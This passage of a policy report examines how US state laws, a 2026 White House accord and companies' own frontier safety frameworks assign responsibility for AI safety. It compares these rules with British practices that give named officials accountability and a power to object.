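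Earlier bills in both states went further. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for carrying out their safety plans. The bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 had a similar requirement. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers instead give the state three contacts to answer its inquiries. A lawyer or a press officer could do that without any say over a model. To address opponents' concerns, California's legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis.

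The New York law will also require large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Someone in the company must therefore review those risks each time, but that person need not be senior.

The White House has asked for more, but only as voluntary commitments. President Trump and six companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed for their companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed instead of Sam Altman. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the auditor. Trump called the accord morally binding,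 but it created no legal requirements.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the first deadlines, which the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

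The accord could create an independent channel at companies that lack one, because the auditor would report to a board committee and not only to the executives who want to launch. The channel's value depends largely on what the auditor may see and who chooses the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Its only commitment on directors' time is that the companies will try to hold one committee meeting by the end of January.

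| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who must be responsible for safety |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force; code voluntary | Under the code, a top executive separate from research and product, and a board committee |
| California SB 53 | In force | The company decides and publishes its arrangements |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The company decides; three contacts for inquiries |
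| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December | An internal team and an independent board committee |

### What companies' own frameworks promise

The contents of companies' own safety frameworks matter more now that laws depend on them. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 per cent means the framework does not mention the subject, and 100 per cent means it meets the highest standard.

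One criterion was whether a company has an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic scored well, for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's role is to help make decisions or to challenge them. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 got partial credit for similar posts, and the other eight companies scored zero.

| Company | All criteria | Governance | Executive risk officer | External audit |
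|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0% | 10% |

OpenAI does better on committees, scoring 90 per cent for both its Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic scored 25 per cent for board oversight because its framework designated no board risk committee. The median company scored 20 per cent on governance, whereas a company that copied the best practice its competitors have put in writing on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent.

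The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company with careful managers and a brief framework would do badly, while one that ignored a detailed framework would do well. xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. The study also covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since rewritten. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework. The criteria do not cover how much time a risk officer has, so a company whose chief scientist did the job part-time could score as well as one with a full-time risk officer.

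### A name without power

Naming someone responsible for a programme is easy, but a common complaint is that a person without enough time or any authority to stop the programme only takes the blame. The owner of the Service Modernisation Programme can approve spending of £5 million and postpone some milestones, but can only recommend pausing or ending the programme. The minister and the department's boards make that decision. If the programme fails, a parliamentary committee can summon the owner to explain. The minister may also give the programme less attention because someone else is now responsible for it.

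The complaint is strongest where the official has to carry out decisions made higher up. The owner is accountable for implementation and the minister for policy, but if the policy sets an impossible deadline, missing it will look like bad implementation. If a health minister made the director of her virus laboratory personally responsible for its safety and then refused to pay to replace its faulty airflow system, she could dismiss the director, but the system would still be faulty.

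Defenders of such rules can answer that the threat of blame changes behaviour before anything goes wrong. A bank manager who may have to prove years later that they took reasonable steps has a reason to ask for more staff, put warnings in writing and turn down a second job. A British project owner can cite a written time commitment when the department wants to add to their duties. But these benefits depend on the person being able to refuse, and a manager whose only alternative is to resign will often stay and hope that nothing fails.

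Another British rule gives a named official power but leaves the final decision with the leader. The top civil servant in each department answers personally to Parliament for its spending, and can refuse to spend money in a way they think improper or poor value until the minister gives a written direction. In June 2015 Richard Heaton, the top official at the Cabinet Office, objected to a £3 million grant to the children's charity Kids Company. Two ministers directed him in writing to pay it, and the charity closed less than six weeks later. Heaton's objection did not save the money, but the written direction recorded that the ministers knew of his objection and made the decision themselves.

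The AI rules have no equivalent. Their fines fall on companies, and New York's maximum for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.25 per cent of the $400 million that a top model can cost to train. Few companies besides Anthropic have said publicly that one named official can refuse to approve a model. A chief executive could adopt the British practice without any new law. If the head of safety advised against a release, the chief executive could go ahead only by writing down the reasons and sending them to the board's safety committee. This would take a few minutes of the chief executive's time, and they would have to see the warning before releasing the model.
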